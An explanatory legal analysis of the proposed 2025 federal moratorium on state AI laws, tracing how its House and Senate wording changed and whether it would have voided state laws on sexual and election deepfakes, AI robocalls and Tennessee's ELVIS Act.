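# Would the 2025 federal AI moratorium have voided state deepfake and civil-rights laws?

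## What the moratorium said and how its wording changed

In May and June 2025 the United States Congress considered a moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing their laws about artificial intelligence (AI) for ten years. Republicans placed it in H.R. 1, the tax and spending bill known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The House of Representatives passed one version on 22 May, and the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote it in June. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, and no court ever interpreted it.

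Opponents predicted that states would lose protections against deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or recordings of real people) and against discrimination by automated systems. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, wrote in its *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) that the clause would "effectively nullify all state laws around artificial intelligence". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wrote in *4 Reasons the Senate’s AI Pause Should Be Opposed* (2025) that the clause would void most existing state AI laws, and cited a count by the group Public Citizen of more than 170 likely at risk. Supporters replied that general laws had never been at risk. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, listed civil-rights law, unfair-practices law and court-made remedies among the laws that the moratorium exempted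 in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*.

Federal law can displace, or "preempt", state law under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution. The moratorium would have been an "express" preemption, meaning one in which Congress states outright which state laws must give way. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a detailed statement of the supporters' legal case, explains why the moratorium was in a budget bill. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass fiscal legislation by simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Byrd rule lets senators challenge any provision that has no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. The Senate parliamentarian advises on the challenge, and keeping a provision that breaks the rule takes 60 votes. The sponsors therefore had to tie the moratorium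 to federal spending, and much of the redrafting in June concerned that tie.

### The House text

The moratorium is section 43201(c) of the House-passed *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. It directly follows $500 million in funding for modernizing federal computer systems with commercial AI. For ten years from enactment, the moratorium would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing any of their own laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce".

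The committee's first draft had only the verb "regulating", as Zweifel-Keegan quoted it in *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported that the committee added the other two verbs, the interstate-commerce phrase and an exemption for criminal penalties before the House vote of 215 to 214. The interstate-commerce phrase probably narrowed the ban a little. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) judged that the ban would be unlikely to void rules on how a state's own agencies use AI.

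The definitions, however, were broad. The drafters took their definition of AI from a 2020 statute, which describes it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans. An "AI system" was any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that runs on AI "in whole or in part", so a photo editor with a single AI feature would qualify. An automated decision system was any computation, whether based on machine learning, AI, or ordinary statistics and data analysis, that produces a simplified result, such as a score, category or recommendation, "to materially influence or replace human decision making". It did not need to contain AI, so a credit score computed with decades-old statistics would count.

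Much of the moratorium's scope depends on the word "regulating", which the drafters left undefined. Frazier and Thierer think it would cover at least laws that set standards for the design, performance or documentation of AI, or that impose liability or taxes specifically on it. They leave open whether it would also cover general laws that affect AI only incidentally. Haykel acknowledges that a court might limit the word to laws whose title or main focus is AI, but thinks that reading conflicts with the plain meaning of the text.

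The exceptions followed, under the heading "rule of construction". Their layout matters, so here it is in outline. States could go on enforcing:

- (A) any law that
  - (i) has the primary purpose and effect of removing legal obstacles to AI, or of streamlining permits, zoning, procurement and the like so as to help its adoption;
  - (ii) imposes no substantive requirement on AI (design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, tax, fee or other), unless federal law imposes it, or a generally applicable law imposes it "in the same manner" on non-AI systems with comparable functions; *and*
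  - (iii) imposes no fee or bond, unless it is reasonable, cost-based and equal for AI and comparable systems; *or*
- (B) any provision, to the extent that violating it carries a criminal penalty.

Supporters relied on (ii), arguing that a state could keep enforcing a ban on deceptive sales practices against a chatbot if the ban applied equally to a recorded message. But the official print has "and" between (ii) and (iii), and "or" only before (B). Lawyers usually read such a list to mean that part (A) saves a law only if it meets all three conditions. A state civil-rights act fails (i) because no legislature passed it to speed AI adoption. On that reading, the exception for general laws protects almost none of the laws that supporters had in mind.

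Frazier and Thierer, like Zweifel-Keegan, instead presented the items as separate exemptions, any one of which would be enough. That reading has a worse problem, because item (iii) alone would then save every law that charges no fee, including nearly every deepfake or discrimination law in the country, and the moratorium would have barred almost nothing. The drafters probably meant to exempt laws that met (iii) and either (i) or (ii). The compromise text of 29 June, which also cut the pause to five years, supports this interpretation. In it the sponsors rearranged these paragraphs, and Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, thought they probably did so to make the fee condition apply to both of the other exemptions. A court with only the House text would have had to choose between its grammar and its apparent purpose.

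Whichever reading prevailed, a general statute might not have needed an exception. A judge could have held that the ban did not cover a statute against discrimination, because such a statute regulates discrimination and not AI.

That "or" made the criminal-penalty exception independent of the others, and the exception applied to each provision separately. If a statute made an act a crime in one clause and grounds for a civil lawsuit in another, a prosecutor could still have used the first clause, but the second would have needed a different exception.

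### The Senate text

On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Texas Republican Ted Cruz, replaced the direct ban with one tied to federal broadband funding. The Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces the draft. It amended the law governing the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for state broadband. The draft added $500 million to the fund, barred new payments to any state that did not observe the moratorium, and let the Commerce Department take back ("deobligate") money from states that broke it.

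The moratorium was drafted so loosely that it may not have been conditional on funding. The sentence imposing it still said that "no eligible entity" could enforce AI laws, without mentioning whether the entity had taken any money. In the Center for American Progress' *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients*, Nicole Alvarez concluded that it was still a direct federal prohibition, binding from the day of enactment. Her conclusion is hard to fault as a literal reading, though it makes the surrounding funding clauses pointless.

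Two changes to the exceptions drew less notice. The drafters removed the exemption for criminal penalties, so a state that accepted the pause could no longer count on enforcing its AI-specific criminal laws. They also loosened the exception for general laws. A requirement no longer had to apply "in the same manner" to comparable non-AI systems and only had to come from "a generally applicable law, such as a body of common law". Common law is made by judges, but it was only an example, so statutes could presumably qualify too. The drafters kept the "and" between the exceptions.

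Axios (2025) reported that by 23 June the parliamentarian had approved a revised version that called the moratorium a "temporary pause". Cruz published it on 25 June. It bound only states "to which amounts made available under this section are obligated" after enactment. This wording answered Alvarez's objection but led to a new dispute over which amounts it covered.

Cruz said the condition applied only to the new $500 million. In *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a one-page summary, the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff wrote that a state had to pause its AI laws "if - and only if" it chose to take a share of that fund. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, called that claim "wrong" in a two-page memo, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. She pointed out that "this section" meant the whole BEAD statute. States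 had been allotted their money but had not yet committed it to the companies that would lay the cable, and the draft restricted that step as well. Her example was Utah, which had been allotted $317 million and already had AI disclosure laws in force. On her reading, Utah would have to certify that it was not enforcing those laws even if it never asked for any of the new fund. If it refused, the department could withdraw the $317 million and offer it again on the condition that Utah pause them.

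In *The AI Moratorium*, an analysis of the funding clauses for the legal research group LawAI, Bullock and Arnold (2025) took a position between those of the two senators. They agreed with Cruz that the pause would bind only states that accepted money after enactment. But the power to take money back covered all "grant funds", old and new. A state that accepted any share of the $500 million and was later found to have enforced a forbidden law, even by mistake, could lose its entire broadband allotment. On that basis, accepting looks like a bad deal for a state in Utah's position, because an even split of the new fund among fifty states would give each about $10 million, against $317 million at risk. A state that declined was safer, but if its money was withdrawn for some other reason, such as poor performance, it could have got that money back only by accepting the pause.

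The parliamentarian seems to have shared some of these doubts. Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025) reported on 26 June that she wanted the provision rewritten, and a new draft followed the next day. In an update to *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), the Center for American Progress acknowledged that this draft dealt with nearly every funding problem it had raised. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that by 30 June Cruz's office maintained that existing funding was at risk only for states that took new funding, which is close to what Bullock and Arnold had found. Cantwell now argued instead that the Commerce Secretary could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan until the state accepted money from the new fund.

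The claim that all $42.45 billion in broadband money depended on the moratorium was a fair reading of the drafts before 27 June. But under the last Senate text, a state could apparently have kept both its AI laws and that money by turning down the new fund, provided the department did not pressure it.

### What "void" could mean

The critics' papers use "nullify", "wipe out" and "void", which don't distinguish between three possible outcomes for a state law. The first is permanent repeal, which no version of the moratorium proposed. Under the House text, the law would have stayed on the books but been unenforceable for ten years, after which it could have been enforced again. Under the Senate text from 25 June, a state could have kept enforcing the law if it gave up money. For someone harmed by a deepfake in year three, the first two outcomes would have been much the same. The third is different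 because the victim's own state government would have chosen whether to keep enforcing the law.

The House text also left unclear whether it barred lawsuits by private individuals, which many state laws rely on. It provided that no *state* may "enforce" the laws it covered, and it is debatable whether a private plaintiff's suit in state court counts as enforcement by the state. The drafters probably meant to stop such suits too, since they listed "civil liability" among the requirements that a law could not impose on AI.

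In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) describe two ways companies could have used the courts to hold states to the pause. A company that expected a state to sue it under an AI law could ask a federal court to declare the law unenforceable. A company already facing such a suit could plead the moratorium as a defense and have the state's claims dismissed. Their precedent is *Morales v. Trans World Airlines*, a 1992 Supreme Court case about a similarly worded ban on state regulation of airlines, which courts have taken to let private parties seek injunctions. They were writing about the Senate text, but the House text also contains the words they rely on, that no state "may enforce" any law regulating AI.

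This suggests that the Senate version was more than a grant condition. A state that took the money would have given every company it tried to regulate a legal defense, which even a lenient Commerce Secretary could not have taken away. Arnold and Bullock thought this broke the Byrd rule, because rights for parties outside a grant are not a term of the grant. To fix this, they proposed making loss of the new funding the only penalty, but as of 30 June nobody had made that change.

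### The meaning of "generally applicable"

Every version exempted generally applicable laws in some form, but none defined the term. Cruz relied on this exemption when he promised, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, that the pause would not affect "tech-neutral laws, such as those for consumer protection and intellectual property rights".

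In *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, Bullock (2025) searched in December for case law that would settle what counts as a generally applicable law and found little of use. He could say with confidence only that such a law does not single out AI. That clearly excludes some laws, such as California's 2025 statute on developers of the most advanced models. It leaves open whether the term covers a law that never mentions AI but that legislators passed because of it, such as Tennessee's voice-cloning law, or an older law, written without AI in mind, that happens to burden AI more than other technology. Bullock suggests that four specialists might give four different answers, and he expects courts to split as well.

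Frazier and Thierer offer a way to choose between such readings. Under the presumption against preemption, courts do not read a federal law as displacing the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless that was Congress's "clear and manifest purpose". If "regulating" is ambiguous, a judge who applies the presumption should confine the word to laws with AI as their direct subject, which would leave general statutes in force. The argument is reasonable, but too weak to support the confident assurances based on it. Frazier and Thierer note that lawyers dispute whether the presumption applies at all where Congress has preempted expressly, as it would have here. They also list an opposing canon, under which a list of exceptions implies that Congress meant to allow no others.

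They suggest that a state worried about AI-driven bias in lending might strengthen its anti-discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending". That law would probably have failed under the House text, because automated decision systems were one of the three things the moratorium shielded, and the exception required a law to treat those three the same as other systems. A ban on lending discrimination by any means, including by loan officers, stood a much better chance.

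Many laws would also have come apart in the middle. Zweifel-Keegan expected states to keep enforcing the bulk of their privacy statutes while losing the sections on automated decisions, assuming a court would let the rest stand alone, and Frazier and Thierer make the same distinction between a general law and an "AI-targeted overlay". The unit to examine is therefore often a single provision, and for each one the dispute comes down to three questions, taken in order:

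1. **Does it regulate AI under the bill's definitions?** Those include scoring systems with no AI in them, and a provision need not mention AI to be caught. If the answer is no, the state may enforce it and the exceptions are irrelevant.
2. **If it does, does an exception save it?** The answer can change with the version. A criminal penalty was enough in the House text and counted for nothing in the Senate text, while a general law had to treat comparable non-AI systems the same way in the House text but not in the Senate draft of 5 June.
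3. **If nothing saves it, what would the state lose by enforcing it?** Under the House text, the case itself, for ten years. Under the Senate text from 25 June, a share of the new fund if the state declined it; if the state had accepted, quite possibly the case and its older broadband money too.

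## Laws on sexual deepfakes, election deepfakes and AI robocalls

Most state deepfake laws are only a few years old. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) lists 45 states with laws on sexual deepfakes and 28 with laws on political ones as of 10 July 2025, nine days after the Senate vote. Twelve of the 45 states protected only children or only adults. A year later, Ryan's *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (2026) gave Ballotpedia's new totals as 48 and 33, and noted that the political-deepfake laws of Massachusetts and Hawaii were no longer in effect. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, from the same month, lists 31 states with political-deepfake laws.

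### What each side said would be lost

In mid-May 2025, forty state attorneys general from both parties warned Congress that the moratorium would be "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts" against known AI harms and would endanger hundreds of existing and pending laws, as Gorecki, Chun and Singer reported in *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* (2025). They were probably responding to the committee's first draft, which did not yet exempt criminal penalties, so their warning applies less well to the text the House passed a week later. When Congress took up the idea again in November, 36 attorneys general sent another letter. They wanted to protect laws including those on explicit deepfakes, deception of voters, and spam calls and texts, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal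 Ban*.

Cantwell was more exact in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. She wrote that states could still prosecute people for spreading deepfakes, but victims of sexual deepfakes would lose their right to sue, and election-deepfake laws without criminal penalties would become unenforceable. Her summary covers both the House text and the Senate draft of 5 June. She was too optimistic about the Senate draft, because the committee had removed the exemption for criminal penalties.

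Supporters answered that the pause was much narrower. *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward*, an industry fact sheet from the American Innovators Network, claims that the pause would affect only laws on the architecture, design or training of AI models, leaving rules about conduct in force, and that it would spare laws already in effect. The second claim is wrong, because neither the House wording, which Tuquero (2025) quoted for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, nor any later version exempted existing laws. The first claim overstates the case, since the moratorium covered AI systems as well as models, but it contains the best argument supporters had about deepfakes.

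### Sexual deepfakes

Under Washington's 2024 law on fabricated intimate images, the state can prosecute a person who knowingly shares a realistic fake sexual image of someone without consent, and the victim can sue. The law covers images altered by hand as well as those generated by software, and it mentions AI only as one example.

There is a good argument that a law against sharing sexual deepfakes does not regulate AI at all. The House text shielded the technology but did not mention the pictures it produces or the people who share them. A student who posts a fake nude of a classmate commits the offense by posting it, whatever software was involved. The law places no duty on the company that made the software.

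The argument that deepfake laws don't regulate AI has two weaknesses. The House text covered laws "limiting" or "restricting" AI as well as those regulating it, and a ban on one use of a tool arguably restricts the tool. The exemption for criminal penalties is a bigger problem. Deepfake crimes were the obvious candidates for it, and the drafters had little reason to write it if punishing someone for sharing a deepfake never counted as regulating AI. Courts try not to read a clause in a way that makes it pointless, though legislators sometimes add an exemption just to reassure their colleagues. A judge would probably have accepted the argument for a ban on sharing deepfakes, but it is weaker for a ban on using AI to make them, because that offense is the use of the tool.

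It fails altogether for laws aimed at toolmakers. In May 2026 Minnesota banned AI "nudification", the generation of nude images of real people. Officials can fine companies whose technology enables it, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). The law regulates AI systems about as directly as a state could, and a ten-year moratorium enacted in 2025 would still have been in force.

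Suppose a court had held that Washington's law did regulate AI. The House text would then have split it:

- **The crime** survives under the exemption for criminal penalties.
- **The civil claim** is exposed. It treats AI and manual editing alike, as the exception for general laws required. But on the stricter reading of the House grammar, a law also had to have the purpose of promoting AI, and this one does not.

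Cantwell listed the civil claim among the protections that would be lost, but acknowledged that a court might spare it as "content-neutral". She presumably meant neutral about technology, since a law about sexual images is not neutral about content. It was also unsettled whether a victim's private lawsuit counts as enforcement by the state.

The Senate draft of 5 June would have ended prosecutors' advantage over victims, because both would have had to persuade a court that the law did not regulate AI or that it was generally applicable. Washington's statute had a fair chance on either ground. A state that had criminalized only AI-made images could not have used the exception for general laws, so it could only have argued that a ban on sharing does not regulate AI. The sponsors did not exempt laws on child sexual abuse material by name until the compromise text of 29 June.

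Federal law would have filled part of the gap. The moratorium would not have affected the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, three days before the House vote. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic computer-made ones. It also requires online platforms to remove nonconsensual sexual deepfakes within 48 hours of a victim's request. But it does not punish someone who makes an image and never publishes or threatens to publish it, and it gives victims no right to sue for damages, which was the remedy most at risk under the House text.

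### Election deepfakes

Montana's 2025 law applies to AI-generated campaign material that depicts a candidate or party and is meant to injure their reputation or deceive voters. In the 60 days before an election, such material must carry a notice that AI has significantly edited it. Candidates and parties can sue, and the state's elections regulator can impose civil penalties. California's 2024 law, AB 2839, covered media "intentionally digitally created or modified" to look authentic to a reasonable person, whether or not AI was used. That would include a clip doctored in ordinary editing software.

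Both laws place duties on campaigners rather than developers, so the argument about conduct can be made for both. It is harder to make for Montana's law, because the duty exists only because of the tool a campaigner chose. If that argument failed, no version of the exception for general laws would have protected Montana's law either.

The criminal exemption in the House text might have saved part of Montana's law. Cantwell describes the law as purely civil, but the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), a page by lawyers challenging the law, says that violations can also lead to criminal prosecution. If they are right, the House text would have let Montana prosecute a campaigner for an unlabeled deepfake but not impose a civil penalty for it. The Senate draft would not have protected the prosecution either.

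AB 2839 had a better chance of surviving. It relied on civil suits, so the criminal exemption would not have protected it, but a court could easily have held that a law covering every kind of doctored media does not regulate AI. If the court disagreed, California could still have shown that the law treated AI and other software the same way.

Most states had laws closer to Montana's. WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media* describes disclosure as the predominant approach and cites another California statute, AB 2355, which requires political committees to label an ad as "generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence". Wisconsin also requires disclosure of AI-generated content in political ads. These labeling rules restrict speech less than a ban does, but they would have been among the laws most likely to be voided by the moratorium because they single out AI.

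### Robocalls

California's robocall statute contains both a general rule and an AI-specific one. The decades-old general rule requires a live person to come on the line and get the recipient's consent before an automatic dialer plays a recorded message. A 2024 amendment, AB 2905, also requires the caller to say so if AI generated or significantly altered the recorded voice.

The consent rule applies equally to cloned voices and recordings of actors, so a court would have had little reason to call it a regulation of AI. The disclosure rule applies only to AI voices and would have been at risk under both the House text and the Senate draft. Losing it would have done limited harm, because callers would still have needed consent to play the message. A state whose only robocall law targeted AI callers would have lost more protection.

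Federal robocall rules would have stayed in place even if the moratorium had voided state ones. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bars most calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's prior consent, and lets recipients sue for $500 a call. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* in June 2025, federal trial judges no longer have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the act, but a cloned voice seems clearly artificial under the act's own wording.

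The best-known AI robocall also led to cases under general law. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters heard an imitation of President Biden's voice urging them not to vote in the primary. The FCC fined the political consultant responsible $6 million under its caller-ID rules. New Hampshire prosecuted the consultant for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, under statutes that do not mention AI. A jury acquitted the consultant in June 2025, but the moratorium would not have prevented either case. The loss of protection against AI robocalls looks like the most exaggerated of the losses the attorneys general predicted.

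### What courts have done without a moratorium

The moratorium failed, and courts have since blocked several election-deepfake laws anyway.

**California's AB 2655**, written in 2024, required social media platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Elon Musk's X Corp. was among the challengers, and Judge John Mendez struck the law down on 5 August 2025 (Spoto 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). According to WashU Law, the ground was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. This too was federal preemption.

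**California, AB 2839.** On 29 August Mendez also struck down this law, mainly under the First Amendment. Because it restricted political speech according to its content, he applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), he accepted that California had a compelling interest, citing evidence that political deepfakes can mislead voters and damage trust in elections. But he found that the law was not the least restrictive means of serving that interest. It punished only content that could harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election, and did not cover flattering fakes. It required no actual injury, and it let almost anyone who received a deepfake sue. He also found the law unconstitutionally vague.

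He held, in part, that California already had less restrictive tools, including defamation, privacy and copyright law. Supporters of the moratorium said general laws of this kind would be enough.

Although AB 2839 exempted satire that carried a label, the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) attributes the ruling to a missing satire exemption. Mendez also found defects that went well beyond the law's treatment of satire. California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

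**Hawaii, Act 191.** A federal judge struck down this law under the First Amendment at the end of January 2026, again because the state had less restrictive means available, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The law carried fines and jail time, and the House text would have let Hawaii keep enforcing its criminal provisions.

**Minnesota** bans deepfakes meant to injure a candidate or influence an election, even if they are labeled. The ban is still in force, and as of February 2026 no court had ruled on whether it is constitutional. X Corp. sued, and the trial court paused its constitutional claims during a related appeal but let it pursue a Section 230 claim (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). In December 2025 the judge denied X's request for an early ruling in its favor because X had not shown that the law could harm it and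 so lacked standing, the right to bring the claim (Weld, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, 2025). In the related case, a state legislator did have standing, but the Eighth Circuit refused on 9 February 2026 to suspend the ban because she had waited 16 months to ask (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026).

**Montana.** Dan Bartel, a former legislator, sent out mailers with AI-edited pictures of candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons. He and an allied political committee then sued over the state's labeling law. The law's sponsor told reporters that it "just requires disclosure" (KTVQ, *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*, 2026), and the state's regulator said he would dismiss the complaints against the mailers because they were satire. Judge Susan Watters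 still ruled for Bartel on 16 September 2026, finding that the law likely violates the First Amendment (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). Her order only stops the state from policing ads by Bartel and the committee (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, 2026), so Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else.

Court rulings were probably a greater threat than the moratorium to outright bans on political deepfakes. AB 2839 had been under an injunction for seven months when the House voted, so it was already hard to count it among the laws Congress was about to cancel. A court ruling also has no expiry date, while the moratorium would have ended after ten years.

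The answer is less clear for labeling laws. Of these cases, only Montana's involves a law that mainly required a label, and the order protects two parties in one state. The House text would have threatened AI-specific labeling rules in every state. States can also recover more easily from a loss in court than they could have from the moratorium. Mendez suggested ways to narrow AB 2839, such as limiting it to false statements about when and where to vote, or letting only harmed candidates sue. Under the moratorium, a narrower law that still singled out AI would have been just as unenforceable.

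The moratorium was a more serious danger to state laws on sexual deepfakes than court challenges were. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought a law against AI-generated intimate images much easier to defend than California's restrictions on political speech. Early results in Minnesota loosely fit that view, since a federal judge has twice refused to block the state's nudification ban in a suit by xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot. But the part of the ruling quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) is about xAI's delay. The company sued five days before the law took effect, and the judge took that as a sign that it did not fear irreparable harm.

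## Tennessee's voice-cloning law, the Blackburn–Cruz compromise and the 99–1 vote

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, fought the moratorium partly because she thought it would block her state's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law against cloning people's voices without permission. On 29 June 2025, she and Cruz wrote a compromise that conditionally exempted such laws by name. That evening, two lawyers argued that the condition would probably cancel the exemption.

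### What the ELVIS Act covers

ELVIS stands for Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security. The enacted text, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024), amends a 1984 law on personal rights. It gives every individual, famous or not, a property right in the use of their name, photograph, voice and likeness. It defines a "voice" as any sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the person's actual voice or a simulation.

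People can sue:

- anyone who knowingly uses their identity in advertising or fundraising without consent;
- anyone who makes their voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that they did not authorize it, whether or not money is involved;
- anyone who distributes an "algorithm, software, tool, or other technology, service, or device" whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness, again knowing that the person did not authorize it.

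A record company can sue on behalf of an artist under exclusive contract. The act exempts news, criticism, satire and parody to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

The toolmaker clause covers a tool only if its main purpose is producing a *particular* person's voice or image. A model trained on one singer's recordings fits that description, but a general service that can clone anyone from a short sample arguably does not. The clause is therefore narrower than the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) suggested when it wrote that the clause "takes direct aim at AI platforms".

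The act does not mention AI, and a recording by a human impressionist or a clip spliced together by hand could violate it. But another law firm, Alston & Bird, describes it as a response to the spread of AI-generated music that mimicked well-known performers.

### The act under the House and Senate texts

Under the House text, a court could well have held that the advertising and publishing rules, much like a ban on sharing sexual deepfakes, regulated conduct rather than AI.

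The toolmaker clause was more likely to be voided, because it imposes civil liability for distributing software. Its best defense was the exception for general laws, with its equal-treatment test. The clause's wording passes that test, because "tool" also covers a program that stitches a celebrity's recorded words into new sentences without AI, and its maker would be just as liable. But nearly every actual defendant would be distributing AI. On the stricter reading of the House text's grammar, the clause would have been voided even if it passed the test.

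Under the Senate draft of 5 June, the act only had to count as a "generally applicable law" to survive. Tennessee could have pointed out that its act covers any technology and amends a forty-year-old statute. It could also have quoted Cruz's promise that the pause would not touch intellectual property rights, since the act creates a property right. An AI company would have replied that legislators had AI in mind and that AI companies would pay nearly all the damages. Tennessee probably had the better case, because judges usually start with the words of a statute rather than the reasons for passing it. But the company could have cited the word "algorithm" in the toolmaker clause as textual support.

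Blackburn, however, said at a joint appearance with Cantwell on 18 June that a moratorium would "prohibit our state from implementing" the act (Senate Commerce Committee, *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium*, 2025). Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, thought the state "would have an argument under the exception" when it applied its traditional consumer laws to AI. But he expected technology companies to argue that the moratorium blocked those laws whenever a product had an AI component.

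### The compromise text

Blackburn announced the deal on Sunday 29 June, according to The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*. The Congressional Record (2025) prints the full text as amendment 2602. The amendment kept the House wording of the ban but cut its length from ten years to five and applied it only to states that took a share of the new $500 million broadband fund.

The important change was in the exception for general laws. A state could still impose a requirement on AI if the requirement came from federal law or from:

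- "a generally applicable law or regulation",
- such as one on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, or a person's name, image, voice or likeness, "or a body of common law,"
- "that may address, without undue or disproportionate burden," AI and automated decision systems
- in order to carry out the broader purposes of "the law or regulation".

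Earlier drafts had exempted general laws regardless of how much they burdened AI. The compromise shortened the pause, but it also added the condition about burden, which made the main exception harder to use. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, called the amendment "dangerously worse" in this respect because even long-standing common law would have to meet the condition.

The R Street Institute, by contrast, wrote that the new language "clarifies what was already true", that general laws were exempt, and that the list named only a few examples. It expected states to abuse the exception by passing laws that regulated AI under another label.

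Bullock and Arnold argued that the compromise would probably fail to protect the ELVIS Act. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. A comma separates the burden clause from the list before it. That suggests the clause qualifies every item on the list, and not only the last one, common law.
2. Common law is general by nature and unlikely to burden AI more than anything else. A condition that applied to common law alone would have had almost nothing to do.
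3. So a law on the list keeps its exemption only if it puts no undue or disproportionate burden on AI.
4. The ELVIS Act "almost exclusively" targets AI systems and their output, and AI companies would bear nearly all of its effect. Its burden is therefore disproportionate, and it loses the exemption.

The critics have the stronger reading on the first three steps. The clause ends by referring to the purposes of "the law or regulation", which repeats the words at the head of the list and fits poorly with common law alone. R Street disagreed with the critics but did not say what else the burden clause might be for. Its own reading would also have given Blackburn very little. If the list only illustrates what "generally applicable" means, the mention of child safety does nothing to protect a child-safety law written specifically for AI chatbots.

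The meaning therefore depends a good deal on the comma before "that may address". The official print has the comma, but the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, which gives Cantwell's objections, quotes the passage without it. Without the comma, the condition attaches much more easily to common law alone.

The fourth step is weaker because the text doesn't specify what the burden must be disproportionate to. Bullock and Arnold compare the burden on AI with the burden on other technology, and the ELVIS Act does badly on that test. But the next words are about the purposes of the law, so a judge could instead have asked whether the burden was out of proportion to those purposes. The act does well on that test, because a law against unauthorized voice cloning can hardly avoid burdening cloning software, and this one applies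 only to people who know they lack permission. A judge might also have hesitated to hold that an exemption for laws on "voice, or likeness" left out the best-known law of that kind. The act's advertising and publishing rules would probably have survived the compromise, but it's unclear whether the toolmaker clause would have.

Suppose Tennessee had taken the money and a singer had then sued the maker of a model that imitated her. The company would have asked the court to dismiss the case. The judge would have had to decide whether a private lawsuit counts as enforcement by the state, whether the toolmaker clause regulates AI, and whether the act is generally applicable. The judge would then have had to apply the burden clause, which depends partly on facts that can seldom be settled without evidence, such as who gets sued under the act and what it costs them to comply. Cantwell's office said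 that the people suing would have to prove the burden was acceptable, but the text does not assign that task to either side. A case that took three years to get through an appeal would have used up more than half of the pause. Tennessee could have avoided these disputes by turning down the new fund.

Cantwell's office listed many other laws that it thought the burden clause would endanger. Its best examples involved lawsuits accusing social media companies of designing feeds that addict children. A feed that ranks and recommends videos comes close to the bill's definition of an automated decision system, and a child-safety law aimed at such feeds is meant to burden them. The office's claim about decades-old robocall laws is much less convincing. Arkansas has restricted automatic dialers since 1981, but a machine that works through a list of phone numbers makes no prediction, recommendation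 or decision, so it is hard to see how it counts as AI.

### How the deal collapsed

State officials had been lobbying against the moratorium all month. A bipartisan group of 260 state legislators wrote to Congress to oppose it, and so did 17 Republican governors. The governors, who were from Cruz's own party, warned that the moratorium would damage their ability to protect their residents. On Friday 27 June, Blackburn's office said she would offer an amendment to remove the moratorium, as Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported. Two days later, she had a deal with Cruz instead.

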